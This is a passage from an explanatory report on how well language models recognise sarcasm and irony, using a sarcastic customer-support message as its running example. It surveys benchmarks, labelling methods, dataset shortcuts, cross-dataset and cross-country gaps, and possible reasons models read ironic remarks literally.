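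As a check, the researchers shuffled all the words in each story, leaving the question and answer options intact, and the three best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, including irony. They did not run this check on people, who would probably have found the shuffled stories very hard to follow. The result suggests that these models could often answer from the presence of certain words, such as "fighting" near "pleasant", without following who did what. The check would be worth repeating on current models.

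*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test, with 28,000 questions across 14 tasks. One task has 2,000 short exchanges in which the second speaker answers "yes" and then adds a figure of speech, and the model has to decide whether that speaker agrees or is being sarcastic. In an invented customer service example, an agent writes "Our refunds are quick" and the customer replies, "Yes, as quick as a glacier." This can be easier than the refund chat because a model that knows how slowly glaciers move can spot the contradiction in the message without knowing anything about the refund. Across the whole benchmark, the nine models, none newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did noticeably worse than people, and their scores varied more from task to task than people's did.

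### Comparing models with people

By 2023, one model was doing slightly better than people on a story test of irony. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used 12 short stories that each end in an ironic or a sincere remark. The models and 50 people wrote, in their own words, whether they thought the speaker believed the remark, and human coders marked the answers. Some GPT replies began with "Yes" and then explained that the speaker did not believe the remark, and the coders marked these by the explanation.

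GPT-4 scored higher than people, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B scored lower than people. GPT-3.5 recognized every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones, while Llama 2 made mistakes on both, so it was poor at telling them apart. An assistant like GPT-3.5 would correctly take a happy customer's thanks as sincere, but it would also take some sarcastic thanks as sincere.

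The researchers gave each model all the stories in one chat and repeated this in 15 separate chats. GPT-3.5 made more errors on the early stories than on the later ones, plausibly because by the fifth or sixth story about whether someone meant what they said, it had more reason to expect irony. A customer's sarcastic message doesn't follow a series of similar examples.

Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, in *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, tested GPT-4 and OpenAI's later model o3 with 56 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair end with the same remark, which is sarcastic in one and sincere in the other, so a model can't get both right by reacting to the remark alone. Sometimes the stories differ by only one word, such as "slowly" in place of "quickly". The researchers also asked plain questions about what happened in each story, to distinguish failures to spot sarcasm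 from failures to understand the situation.

| | Understanding the story | Understanding the sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| o3 | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| People | 94.2% | 91.5% |

On the sarcasm questions, o3 outscored people by about four out of 224. The human group was small and included no native speakers of the test's language, so the researchers do not claim that o3 is better than people. They suggest that some participants may not have known the rules or slang of the sports in the stories. GPT-4's drop from the first column to the second is more informative because it shows that the model sometimes understood what had happened and still misread the remark.

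The study also gives some evidence that questions hinting at sarcasm don't always make it easier to detect. Yes-or-no and fixed-choice questions suggest that a remark might not be literal, yet GPT-4 scored 84.8 percent on them, compared with 89.3 percent on open questions such as what a speaker meant. The researchers think that a narrow set of answers pushes models towards the literal reading.

Story tests have become much easier for models since then. *PragReST* (2026) describes extra training that took Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to 85.8 percent on PragMega as a whole, against 86.4 percent for people. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 97 percent on PragMega's irony stories in the tests that Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) ran for *PILAPS*. As the human score shows, people do not always choose the "correct" answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that experts set these answers, and that people vary widely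 in how they use and understand such language.

### Naming the type of sarcasm

Identifying the type of sarcasm in a remark is much harder for models. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took 690 lines from MUStARD, a set of short TV dialogues, and sorted the sarcastic ones into seven types. Four people labeled every line, and when fewer than three agreed, they discussed the line and voted. A fifth person then labeled all the lines independently, which gives an idea of how well a careful human reader can do.

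Gemini 2.5 had the best macro F1 among the models, 0.37, while the fifth person scored 0.67. Gemini's prompt told it to name the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the remark, and then to look for a mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy, 57 percent, when prompted to reason step by step. That is only about six points better than a program that always answered "not sarcasm" would do, because about half of the lines are sincere.

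The table gives the share of lines of each type that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled correctly with the emotion prompt, next to the fifth person's results.

| Type | What it is | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | Frustration behind a polite surface | 9% | 39% |
| Deadpan | A flat, emotionless tone | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | Insincere compliments or courtesy | 33% | 57% |
| Obnoxious | Rude remarks aimed at someone | 39% | 67% |
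| Raging | Exaggerated anger | 42% | 71% |
| Manic | Wild, excessive enthusiasm | 20% | 75% |
| Self-deprecating | Mocking oneself | 35% | 87% |
| Not sarcasm | | 66% | 95% |

Some of these rows are based on very few lines, and there seem to be only about 12 examples of raging sarcasm. The models are also old. But the three types that the fifth person found hardest are the ones that best fit a tired customer. The example of brooding sarcasm in *Sarc7* is "Sure, I'd love to stay late again — who needs weekends?" "Great, that was really helpful" could be brooding, deadpan or polite depending on how the customer said it, which even a person may not be able to tell from a written chat.

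A support team needs to know whether a customer is joking or furious, but rarely needs to know the exact type of sarcasm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on most types of sarcasm with the emotion prompt than with the step-by-step prompt, but it also called about a third of the sincere lines sarcastic. With the step-by-step prompt, it recognized 91 percent of the sincere lines as sincere.

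## Why high test scores may not carry over to real messages

An irony score measures how closely a model's answers match the labels in a test set. Labels from writers, hashtags and outside readers often differ for the same message, so a model can score well against one kind of label and badly against another.

### Who decides that a message is sarcastic

Tags are the easiest way to label sarcasm. Researchers collect tweets with #sarcasm, or Reddit comments that end in "/s", and label them sarcastic, then label random untagged posts sincere. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) lists several problems with this method. The tag can be the topic of the post, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and a post without a tag can still be sarcastic. Writers may also add tags mainly when readers would otherwise take them literally, so tagged posts may be an unusual sample. A frustrated customer is unlikely to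 add "/s" to a message to a chat assistant.

Outside readers avoid these problems but don't know what the writer meant. Oprea and Magdy looked at 1,832 tweets from an earlier dataset, 831 of which had carried a sarcasm tag. Annotators who had read all the tweets with the tags removed judged 58 percent of those 831 not sarcastic. The counts alone don't show whether many of the tags didn't mark sarcasm or the annotators couldn't see it without them.

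Oprea and Magdy built their own dataset from tweets labeled by the people who wrote them. Twitter users submitted one sarcastic and three sincere tweets that they had posted at least two days earlier, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrote it in plain language. After quality checks, including a linguist's review of the explanations, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets remained, none with the usual sarcasm tags.

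One of the sarcastic tweets thanks someone for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and adds, "You did not disappoint!" The tweet's writer explained that the author had berated them at the signing, and the plain version of the tweet mentions embarrassment in front of a large audience. To anyone who wasn't there, the tweet looks like sincere praise, just as the refund customer's "Great, that was really helpful" looks like thanks.

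Labels from the people who wrote the tweets have weaknesses too. The writers chose which tweets to submit, and they probably picked ones they remembered as clearly sarcastic. The survey also fixed the ratio of sarcastic to sincere tweets, so the dataset doesn't show how common sarcasm is. But a company wants to know what its customers meant, and only the customers can tell it. Readers' labels show whether an attentive outsider would have noticed the sarcasm.

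*Reactive Supervision* (2020) describes a way to collect both kinds of label automatically from online conversations. Support logs could supply similar labels. If the assistant replies "You're welcome!" and the customer writes back "I was being sarcastic", the customer has labeled the earlier message. These labels would cover only sarcasm that the assistant missed and the customer then pointed out.

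### How well people do in writing

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), by Kruger and colleagues, reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they communicated by e-mail. E-mail lacks gesture, emphasis and intonation, and writers find it hard to set aside their own point of view. They "hear" the tone they intend as they write. The refund customer probably hears a weary voice in "Great, that was really helpful" and may assume the shop will hear it too.

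Oprea and Magdy's data show how much readers miss. Three annotators read each test tweet, and the majority decided whether it was sarcastic.

| | Readers judged it sarcastic | Readers judged it sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Writer meant it sincerely | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30 percent of the sarcastic tweets, and 45 percent of the tweets they flagged as sarcastic were sincere, which gives an F1 of 0.616. They didn't agree much with each other either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair of readers.

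The neural networks of the time did much worse. The best one had an F1 of 0.364 on these tweets, although it had reached 0.874 on a dataset labeled by hashtag. Part of that drop may come from the small share of sarcastic tweets in the test set, about a fifth. A program that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of about 0.3, which the network barely beat. It caught 79 percent of the sarcastic tweets, but roughly three of every four tweets it flagged were not sarcastic.

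An F1 of 0.616 is roughly the best score to expect from people reading single tweets from strangers. A support agent who can see three identical menus above the message should do better. If a model scores far above 0.616 on writers' labels from the text alone, it may detect sarcasm better than three crowd workers, but it may also be using patterns in the data unrelated to meaning.

The labels also affect what the 2026 scores mean. Researchers collected TweetEval's irony tweets by hashtag, and annotators then checked them. Several models score 91 on these tweets, which means they agree closely with the annotators. The scores don't measure how often the models recovered what the writers meant, and people's own results suggest that this rate could be quite different.

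### From one dataset to another

A sarcasm detector trained on tweets may not work on forum posts or support chats, because sarcasm may look different in each. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, tested whether three small neural networks, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, could detect sarcasm across datasets. They trained each network on one dataset at a time, then tested it on that dataset and on three others.

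One of the four datasets was new. Jang and Frassinelli asked 188 people to type replies to everyday situations involving an imaginary friend or colleague called Steve. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday, though you don't own any plants. Someone replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The writers then rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and other people rated the replies too.

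Each dataset had equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere texts, so guessing at random would give an F-score of about 0.5. The table shows the range of scores across the three networks.

| Training data | Who labeled it | Score on the same dataset | Score on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate forum posts | Readers | 0.77–0.80 | 0.37–0.54 |
| Replies to Steve | Writers and readers | 0.65–0.73 | 0.39–0.59 |
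| Sitcom lines | Readers | 0.43–0.63 | 0.35–0.53 |
| Tweets | Writers | 0.41–0.59 | 0.34–0.59 |

No network scored above 0.59 on a dataset it hadn't trained on, and many did worse than guessing. Networks trained on the debate posts got the best scores when tested on other debate posts, but some of the weakest on the other datasets. Training BERT on all four datasets together didn't solve the problem, since its average of 0.71 was still below what it reached on the two easiest datasets alone.

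Writers and readers labeled the same Steve replies, so their labels can be compared directly. The networks scored three to five points higher on readers' labels than on writers' labels. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a network, like an outside reader, has only the words and no access to the writer's motives.

They attribute the poor transfer to differences in style. Sarcasm on the debate forums is aggressive, the sitcom lines are mostly friendly mockery, and many of the tweets make fun of the writer. A word count is consistent with this explanation. It covered the sarcastic texts that BERT caught only after training on the same dataset. The debate posts among them contained many angry words and swear words. The sitcom lines had many words about family and achievement, which may reflect what the characters in *The Big Bang Theory* like to talk about. A detector that had learned to look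 for debate-forum anger would find little in "Great, that was really helpful", which contains no insult or swear word.

The networks scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher when they were also given the situation that came before the remark. Jang and Frassinelli acknowledge that the gain may have been small because they simply joined the two texts together and trained briefly. The result therefore may not contradict the evidence that people rely heavily on context.

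A language model that hasn't been trained on a particular sarcasm dataset won't learn that dataset's patterns in the same way, but its scores can still vary a lot with the material, as GPT-4 Turbo's did in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The risk is greater for a company that trains a model on a public sarcasm dataset to improve its scores, because the improvement may hold only for messages that resemble the training data.

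Transfer doesn't always fail so badly. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, XLM-RoBERTa trained on debate forum posts had an F1 of 0.788 on other posts from the same source and 0.642 on TweetEval's irony tweets. The study presents this as a loss of almost 15 points. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained on the tweets themselves, which got 0.688 on them, so training on the wrong kind of text cost about five points. (The study also reports a total collapse in the other direction, from tweets to forum posts, but its section on limitations says that a technical error prevented that run from finishing.)

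### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a test set but has nothing to do with the meaning. Suppose someone builds a test with sarcastic messages written by a language model and sincere ones from a real support log. A detector could get nearly every answer right by recognizing machine-written text, but that would not help it detect sarcasm from real customers.

Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found a gap of this kind. Language models were almost perfect at detecting sarcasm in machine-written data but did no better than random guessing on human speech. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, and they combine three kinds of evidence:

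- **Hidden states.** These are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Their geometry, meaning which texts end up close together, can show what the model is using to tell texts apart.
- **Entropy.** This measures how unpredictable a text is. Machine-written text tends to have low entropy, because a model usually picks likely words, and Mahato and colleagues found that the models exploited this signature.
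- **Causal interventions.** Here a researcher changes a suspected cause directly and checks whether the model's behavior changes too. This matters because a feature can be visible inside a model without affecting its answers.

Some researchers conclude that models score high on machine-written tests because they recognize traces of generated text, while missing the cues that irony depends on. That conclusion is too strong for language models in general, since the models in Arslan's test did well on tweets written by people and o3 matched people on paired stories. The finding is more convincing as a warning that a near-perfect score on machine-written sarcasm is poor evidence that a model will recognize a sarcastic customer.

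Other work shows how machine-written sarcasm differs from real sarcasm. In *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data*, Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a small Llama model write ironic and sarcastic tweets imitating real ones. They trained a classifier on a mixture of the two and tracked how quickly it learned each example. More of the machine-written tweets were easy to learn, and they were less varied than the originals. *My life is miserable, have to sign 500 autographs everyday* reports that machine-written boasts phrased as complaints lacked some casual words, swearing and stretched spellings such as "sooooo". A customer who keeps getting the same menu may well use such a spelling sarcastically, as in "sooooo helpful".

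Checking examples by hand does little to catch machine-written ones, because people in the study by Majer and colleagues could not easily tell machine-written tweets from real ones. Adding those tweets to the training data raised the classifier's F1 by up to 10 percent for irony and 15 percent for sarcasm. Machine-written examples can therefore help in training, as long as the test consists of messages that people wrote.

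Material made by people also contains shortcuts. In *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that many advanced detectors for sarcasm in video clips relied on shortcuts in the data, which hurt their performance in realistic conditions. The researchers built a new version of a widely used sitcom dataset without the shortcut signals.

Text length is one of the simplest shortcuts a model can learn, and *When Benchmarks Mislead* gives an example from Urdu news. In one collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. After training on that collection, XLM-RoBERTa labeled 99.7 percent of the articles in a second collection as fake, although only half were. Articles in the second collection averaged about 165 words whether real or fake, so a rule that long articles are fake would produce this result.

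It isn't clear that length was the cause. When the researcher cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained the network, its F1 on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. Either the network didn't rely much on length, or the shortened articles still differed enough in length for it to use. The test covered only Urdu news, so it doesn't show that sarcasm detectors rely on length. A detector could still use length in the debate forum posts, where sarcastic texts average 42 words and sincere ones 56. In the tweets, both kinds average about 14.

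The study recommends three checks before anyone trusts a classifier:

1. Test it on examples from its own dataset that it has not seen.
2. Test it on at least one dataset from a different source, without further training.
3. Control for length and see whether the score holds up.

The first check can't detect shortcuts by itself, because a shortcut in the training examples will also be in the held-out ones. For a support team, the second check might mean taking a detector built on chat messages and testing it on e-mails or another product's chats. The third matters because sarcastic and sincere customer messages could easily differ in length too. If most sincere thanks are one or two words and most sarcastic ones are full sentences, a detector could score well by counting words, then flag every happy customer who writes a full sentence as sarcastic.

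### Sarcasm from different countries

Even a test without shortcuts may cover only some of a company's customers. Of the people who contributed tweets to *iSarcasm*, 56 percent were from the UK and 41 percent from the US. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which trained Indian linguists relabeled tweets that Americans had labeled. Annotators of different nationalities disagreed more than annotators of the same nationality, and the Indian annotators agreed with each other less than the Americans did.

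In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested two small open models on sarcastic texts in American, Australian and Indian English, 150 in each. The title is a slang phrase, which they give as an example of wording a model might not know. But knowing the words isn't always enough. They suggest that Indian readers might not see the sarcasm in a remark, ending in "yay", about being at work while the sun is out.

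| Share of sarcastic texts recognized | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 55% | 49% |

Telling Gemma where the texts came from raised the Australian and Indian scores by only two points each.

The models could also label a text as needing more context, and Gemma's errors differed by country. It labeled 36 of the 150 Australian texts as sincere and 9 as needing context. For the Indian texts, it labeled 18 as sincere and 43 as needing context. Labeling a text as needing context is the less serious error because a system can pass uncertain cases to a person, whereas nobody will recheck a complaint that the model has confidently labeled as sincere.

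The variety of English may not fully explain these gaps. The Australian texts averaged 48 words, the American ones 19 and the Indian ones 14, and the American texts came from a different dataset. Every text was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 100 percent, and the test couldn't measure how often the models would mistake sincere texts for sarcasm in each country. Both models were small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may have smaller gaps.

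An average score can hide these differences from a company with customers in many countries. Suppose its Australian and American customers are equally unhappy and equally sarcastic. A model with Gemma's error rates would misread 24 of every 100 sarcastic Australian complaints as sincere, but only about 3 of every 100 American ones. Australian customers would appear happier in a satisfaction report, and the company might put its effort into the wrong market. To avoid this, the company would first need a separate score for each country, measured on real messages from customers there.

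### What a test set for customer messages would need

None of the main public datasets described here consists of support chats, so a company that wants to know how a model will handle its customers has to build a test from its own logs. The test should use unedited chats, with typos and spellings like "sooooo" left in, and include very short messages. *iSarcasm* required at least five words, which would allow "Great, that was really helpful" but not "Thanks a lot".

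The label should come from the customer where possible. Asking "Were you being sarcastic?" might annoy people, and some would deny it. Oprea and Magdy asked writers to reword their tweets plainly, which is more useful because it also shows what the writer wanted. In one tweet they collected, the writer asks a company whether its drivers take a course in tailgating, and the plain version asks it to make them stop. A company could ask a sample of customers to do the same soon after a chat ends. Many of the angriest won't reply, so the company would still need trained readers to label the remaining chats, and should keep their labels separate from the customers'.

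Human readers and the model both need to see the earlier turns of the conversation. A good test would also include pairs of chats that end in the same words, where one customer's refund has just gone through and the other customer has been shown the same menu three times.

Last, a test needs to contain sarcasm about as often as real messages do. Jang and Frassinelli cite a usual rate of 8 to 12 percent, from research on online debates and talk among friends, but their own dataset and most others contain far more sarcasm. The rate in support chats could be higher or lower, and a company can find out only by labeling a random sample. If the rate is 10 percent, the company would need about 1,000 chats to get 100 sarcastic ones. If a model caught 80 of those, its true recall could still be from about 70 to 88 percent. Getting 100 sarcastic chats from each of five countries would take about 5,000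 chats.

A company can reduce labeling costs by labeling a small random sample to estimate how common sarcasm is, then collecting extra sarcastic messages from chats that are likely to contain them, such as those where the customer made the same request three times. It can measure recall on the sarcastic messages and false alarms on the sincere ones, then use the estimated rate of sarcasm to calculate the precision to expect in practice. Some of the extra messages should come from conversations that did not go obviously wrong. Otherwise, a model could score well by treating every thank-you after a repeated request as sarcasm.

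## Why models take sarcastic remarks at face value

When a language model misreads an ironic remark, it usually takes it literally. Hu and colleagues saw this in models from 2022 or earlier. Cao and colleagues tested much newer models in English and Mandarin Chinese, and their results show how common the mistake still is and which models make it most.

### The PILAPS test

Their test, PILAPS, has 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in each language, on eight kinds of indirect or figurative language. Irony accounts for 45 questions per language, 25 of which are PragMega stories. In one story, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone else, and a friend laughs and says, "You are so slow!" The answer options are that John is an outstanding runner, is not a good runner, needs new running shoes or needs a new computer.

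The other 20 use sitcom dialogue, from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. In one scene, a friend asks a man with a stiff neck whether he has considered massage, and he says he relishes the idea of a stranger rubbing oil on him, meaning that he finds it very unappealing. The researchers condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names so that a model would be less likely to recognize the episode. A support chat is closer to these scenes than to the stories, because no narrator states what has gone wrong.

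The table gives the percentage of irony questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over three wordings of the instructions. Guessing would get 25% right. Ten native speakers of each language answered the dialogue questions.

| | English stories | English dialogue | Chinese stories | Chinese dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
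| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 35 | 53 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 47 | 53 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Native speakers | | 85 | | 90 |

Each language has only 20 dialogue questions, so each question is worth five points. DeepSeek's higher score on English dialogue than on stories therefore means little, and Gemini's lead over the English speakers is only two questions. Most of the other models did worse on dialogue than on stories, by margins too large to dismiss for that reason. Qwen3-32B scored 27 points lower on English dialogue than on English stories, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 17 points lower.

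Cao and colleagues also switched off or minimized the reasoning that the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models can do before they answer. A company that leaves reasoning on may see different scores.

### Which wrong answers models choose

One of the three wrong answers to each irony question is the literal reading, so if a model picked among them at random, a third of its errors would be literal. On the stories, 94 percent of the models' irony errors in English and 85 percent in Chinese were literal. The pattern was more mixed on the dialogue questions, where the researchers could compare models with people.

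| Share of irony errors on dialogue | Literal reading | Loosely linked to the scene | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, English | 54% | 42% | 3% |
| People, English | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Models, Chinese | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| People, Chinese | 15% | 50% | 35% |

The human percentages are based on very few errors. The English speakers' 45 percent is 13 literal readings out of 29 errors, and the Chinese speakers' 15 percent is 3 out of 20. Literal readings are more useful to compare as a share of all answers. Models took the remark at face value in about 25 percent of their answers to the English dialogue and 36 percent in Chinese, while people did so in 6.5 and 1.5 percent. In English, models made this mistake almost four times as often as people, even though it accounted for similar shares of their errors (54 and 45 percent).

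Most of these errors come from the weaker models. Gemini and DeepSeek together gave 12 of the 219 wrong answers on English dialogue. On the English stories, though, Gemini's few mistakes were also literal: all six that it made across the kinds of question Cao and colleagues could sort by error type.

The researchers then tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and theory-of-mind prompting, which asks it to reason about what the speaker thinks, feels and intends. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of errors that were literal readings by one to four percentage points, and theory-of-mind prompting lowered it by one to six. Both effects held in each language, on stories and on dialogue. These figures average over several kinds of figurative language, so the effect on irony alone could be larger or smaller.

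The share of errors that are literal can rise without an increase in the number of literal errors. On the English stories, chain-of-thought prompting slightly improved accuracy, so the number of literal errors hardly changed. Theory-of-mind prompting reduced that number, but some of the literal answers were replaced by a different wrong option. The wording that worked best asked what the speaker meant beyond the literal meaning, which reveals that there may be another meaning.

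Counts like these show what a model answers and not why. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Overlap between the remark and the literal answer

Cao and colleagues suggest that models may choose the literal option because it is so close in meaning to the remark. In the massage scene, the literal option is that the man is enthusiastic about getting a massage, which restates what he said. They did not test this explanation.

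Some of their results fit this explanation. In the English stories, the option that was linked to the scene but not to the remark, such as the running shoes, accounted for only 6 percent of the errors. An option's resemblance to the remark therefore seems to matter much more than its resemblance to the story. But a model that took the friend at his word would produce the same results. To separate the two explanations, researchers could reword the literal options so that they share as little as possible with the remark, or drop the options and ask an open question. Tamás and colleagues got better results from GPT-4 with open questions, which is weak evidence that the options cause some of the errors.

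Overlap can't fully explain misread sarcasm in customer service, because a chat has no list of options. An assistant that replies "You're welcome!" to the refund customer had no literal answer to match.

A related idea, with more experimental support, is that models read remarks literally because they don't compare what the speaker said with what the speaker could have said. A customer pleased about a refund would probably mention it, but a customer who writes "Great, that was really helpful" after getting the same menu for the third time doesn't mention anything that helped. *PragREST* describes training that teaches models to make this comparison. A language model sorted the wrong answers on PragMega by type, and after the training, errors from reading literally fell from 30 to 15 and errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22.

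The control condition, in which the researchers trained models the same way but without the comparison, weakens the case. This training alone raised Qwen3-14B from 81.7 to 84.6 percent on PragMega, and adding the comparison produced only about two more correct answers. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, the comparison added three points. Practice at reading implied meaning clearly helps, and the comparison may help a little more. The error counts also cover all seven kinds of language in PragMega, not just irony.

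### Praise that is usually sincere

People who write "really helpful" usually mean it, so a model that has learned from ordinary writing may start from the sincere reading. For the same reason, the earlier calculation needed a strong prior before sarcasm became the better guess. This starting point is sensible, but it becomes a mistake when the model keeps the sincere reading even after the customer has received the same menu three times.

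The nearest experimental evidence comes from idioms. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how models process phrases whose usual meaning is figurative. Early parts of the network retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. Later, both meanings remain available along competing pathways, and the surrounding text can influence which one the model uses. Models thus seem to retrieve the usual meaning of a familiar phrase by default. Because the usual meaning of "really helpful" is praise, the same process would favor the literal reading of a sarcastic thank-you.

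That last step is conjecture. A direct test would count how often a phrase is sincere in a model's training text and check whether the model's errors correlate with that count. The idea also doesn't explain every case where a model reads a remark literally. "You are so slow!" contains no praise, and a model that concludes from it that John is a poor runner has taken an insult at face value. PILAPS mixes ironic praise with ironic criticism, and its breakdown of errors doesn't separate them.

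### Missing knowledge of the situation

Much better evidence shows that a model can't recognize irony without knowing what happened. In one story pair from Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, Lara tries on a dress and asks Simon whether it fits, and he replies that it must be custom made. The dress fits perfectly in one version and is far too long in the other, so a reader who sees only the reply can't tell whether it is ironic. Accuracy also dropped when Hu and colleagues removed the stories from their tests.

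Even when the situation is described, a remark's meaning can be unclear because the description leaves out too much. *DRInQ* (2026), a study of how context changes what a remark implies, discusses a situation that a person wrote to give a remark one particular meaning. That meaning was plausible, but it depended on the speakers' tone, their relationship and earlier events, which the writer hadn't mentioned. Without those details, the speaker could also have been consoling a disappointed partner or thanking someone for trying.

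Missing context explains errors on single tweets well, as it does errors in a satisfaction report that looks at each customer's last message on its own. It doesn't explain the errors on the PILAPS stories. The story about John includes the fact that he finished far ahead of the others, yet several models still got about half of such questions wrong. Tamás and colleagues found that GPT-4 also misread some remarks in stories it had understood. A shop can remove one cause of literal misreadings by giving its assistant the full conversation and the refund records, but a weak model may still make them.

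### Sarcasm with no clash to detect

Many detectors look for a clash between positive words and a negative situation. The system in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication" because it found no gap between its scores for the wording and for the expected feeling. Its separate score for whether the speaker intends sarcasm was only 0.10. The researchers call such cases "positive sarcasm" and say they are inherently difficult for their method.

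There probably was a clash in this example, and the system's failure to detect it looks like another result of not knowing the situation. The system reads one text at a time, so it has to assume a likely background before it can judge what a person would normally feel. For a sentence of warm praise, a likely background is a pleasant publication. A reader who had seen a spiteful pamphlet would spot the contradiction at once.

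Other sarcastic remarks, such as the refund customer's request to see the menu one more time, contain no praise that conflicts with the situation. To recognize the sarcasm, a model has to infer that the customer probably doesn't want to see a menu that has already failed three times.

The same study gives some support to the idea that clashes are a limited guide to sarcasm. Its system found a clash in 24.5 percent of the texts it classified correctly and in 28.6 percent of those it got wrong, so a visible clash didn't make its answer more reliable. The result comes from single texts from debate forums and Twitter, and a clash with facts in a support log might be a better signal.

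### Working out the meaning and not using it

A model that replies literally may still have worked out the intended meaning, without that information affecting what it writes. Researchers look for the information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on wording it has never seen, the hidden states contain the property in some form.

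Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, ran such a test on messages from people sharing something they had made. Some wanted admiration and others wanted criticism. Both kinds of message ended in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before those words showed which one the sender wanted.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the probe identified what the sender wanted without error, while a classifier that saw only the individual words did no better than chance. The model's replies were much less reliable. When the sender wanted admiration, about a third of the replies offered unrequested feedback. Kwon then shifted the hidden states in a direction associated with wanting admiration, and the share of suitable replies rose from 65 to 98 percent. This result is stronger evidence than the probe alone because the shift changed the model's behavior.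 At that strength, though, the shift could also override an explicit request for criticism.

All six models that Kwon tested represented the sender's wish, but three often failed to act on it. If sarcasm works similarly, some assistants may detect that the refund customer is fed up and still write "You're welcome!" The small model that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used fits this explanation, since it interpreted ironic remarks well once they told it that the speaker wasn't sincere. But Kwon's senders meant what they said, and a probe that can detect a sincere wish might fail on irony.

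There is little research on irony itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, list how models represent sarcasm among ten questions that had no specific research behind them. Part of that question is whether models represent the literal and intended meanings separately. The team gave the question to an AI research agent, but only to produce material for testing a system that checks research, so the exercise doesn't settle it. Mahato and colleagues examined hidden states, but mainly to find out whether detectors relied on shortcuts. The *Emo-H2A* measurement, in which a positive word carried less positive feeling after a bad situation, is more relevant but covers only one very small model.

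### Training assistants to be agreeable

Companies tune chat assistants on people's preferences between replies, which could reward agreeable replies. An assistant that has learned to be agreeable might also be more likely to take sarcastic praise as sincere. The available evidence doesn't support this idea, although it doesn't test it directly.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, compared the same models after pretraining on large amounts of text, after further training on example answers, and after tuning on preferences. Each model read a short conversation with two possible replies and explained what the speaker meant by each. In one conversation, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and the sarcastic reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1 judged which explanation was better, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with human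 ratings of a sample. The preference-tuned versions beat the pretrained ones in 80 to 90 percent of comparisons, and also beat the versions trained on example answers but not on preferences.

Preference tuning doesn't always help. *PragREST* tested a preference-based method that trains on questions about social situations, and Qwen3-14B's score on PragMega fell from 82 to 78 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

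Yu and colleagues didn't separate irony from other indirect language, and they asked each model directly what the speaker meant. A tendency to be agreeable would be more likely to show in a model's reply to the speaker than in its answer to that question. Kwon found that the pretrained versions of two models represented the sender's wish as clearly as the tuned versions did, so tuning doesn't seem to erase that information, but it might still affect whether an assistant uses it. A useful experiment would give the sarcastic refund message to a model before and after preference tuning, and compare its answer to "What does the customer mean?" with the reply it sends.

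### Why a small model has a larger problem

The "8B" in a name such as Llama-3-8B means the model has 8 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Small models cost less to run, which appeals to companies with millions of messages to process. In the PILAPS results, every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer got 35 to 47 percent of the English irony dialogue right. Cao and colleagues also tested four more models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. These scored 45 to 51 percent on the English irony stories and 22 to 32 percent on the dialogue, where guessing scores 25 percent.

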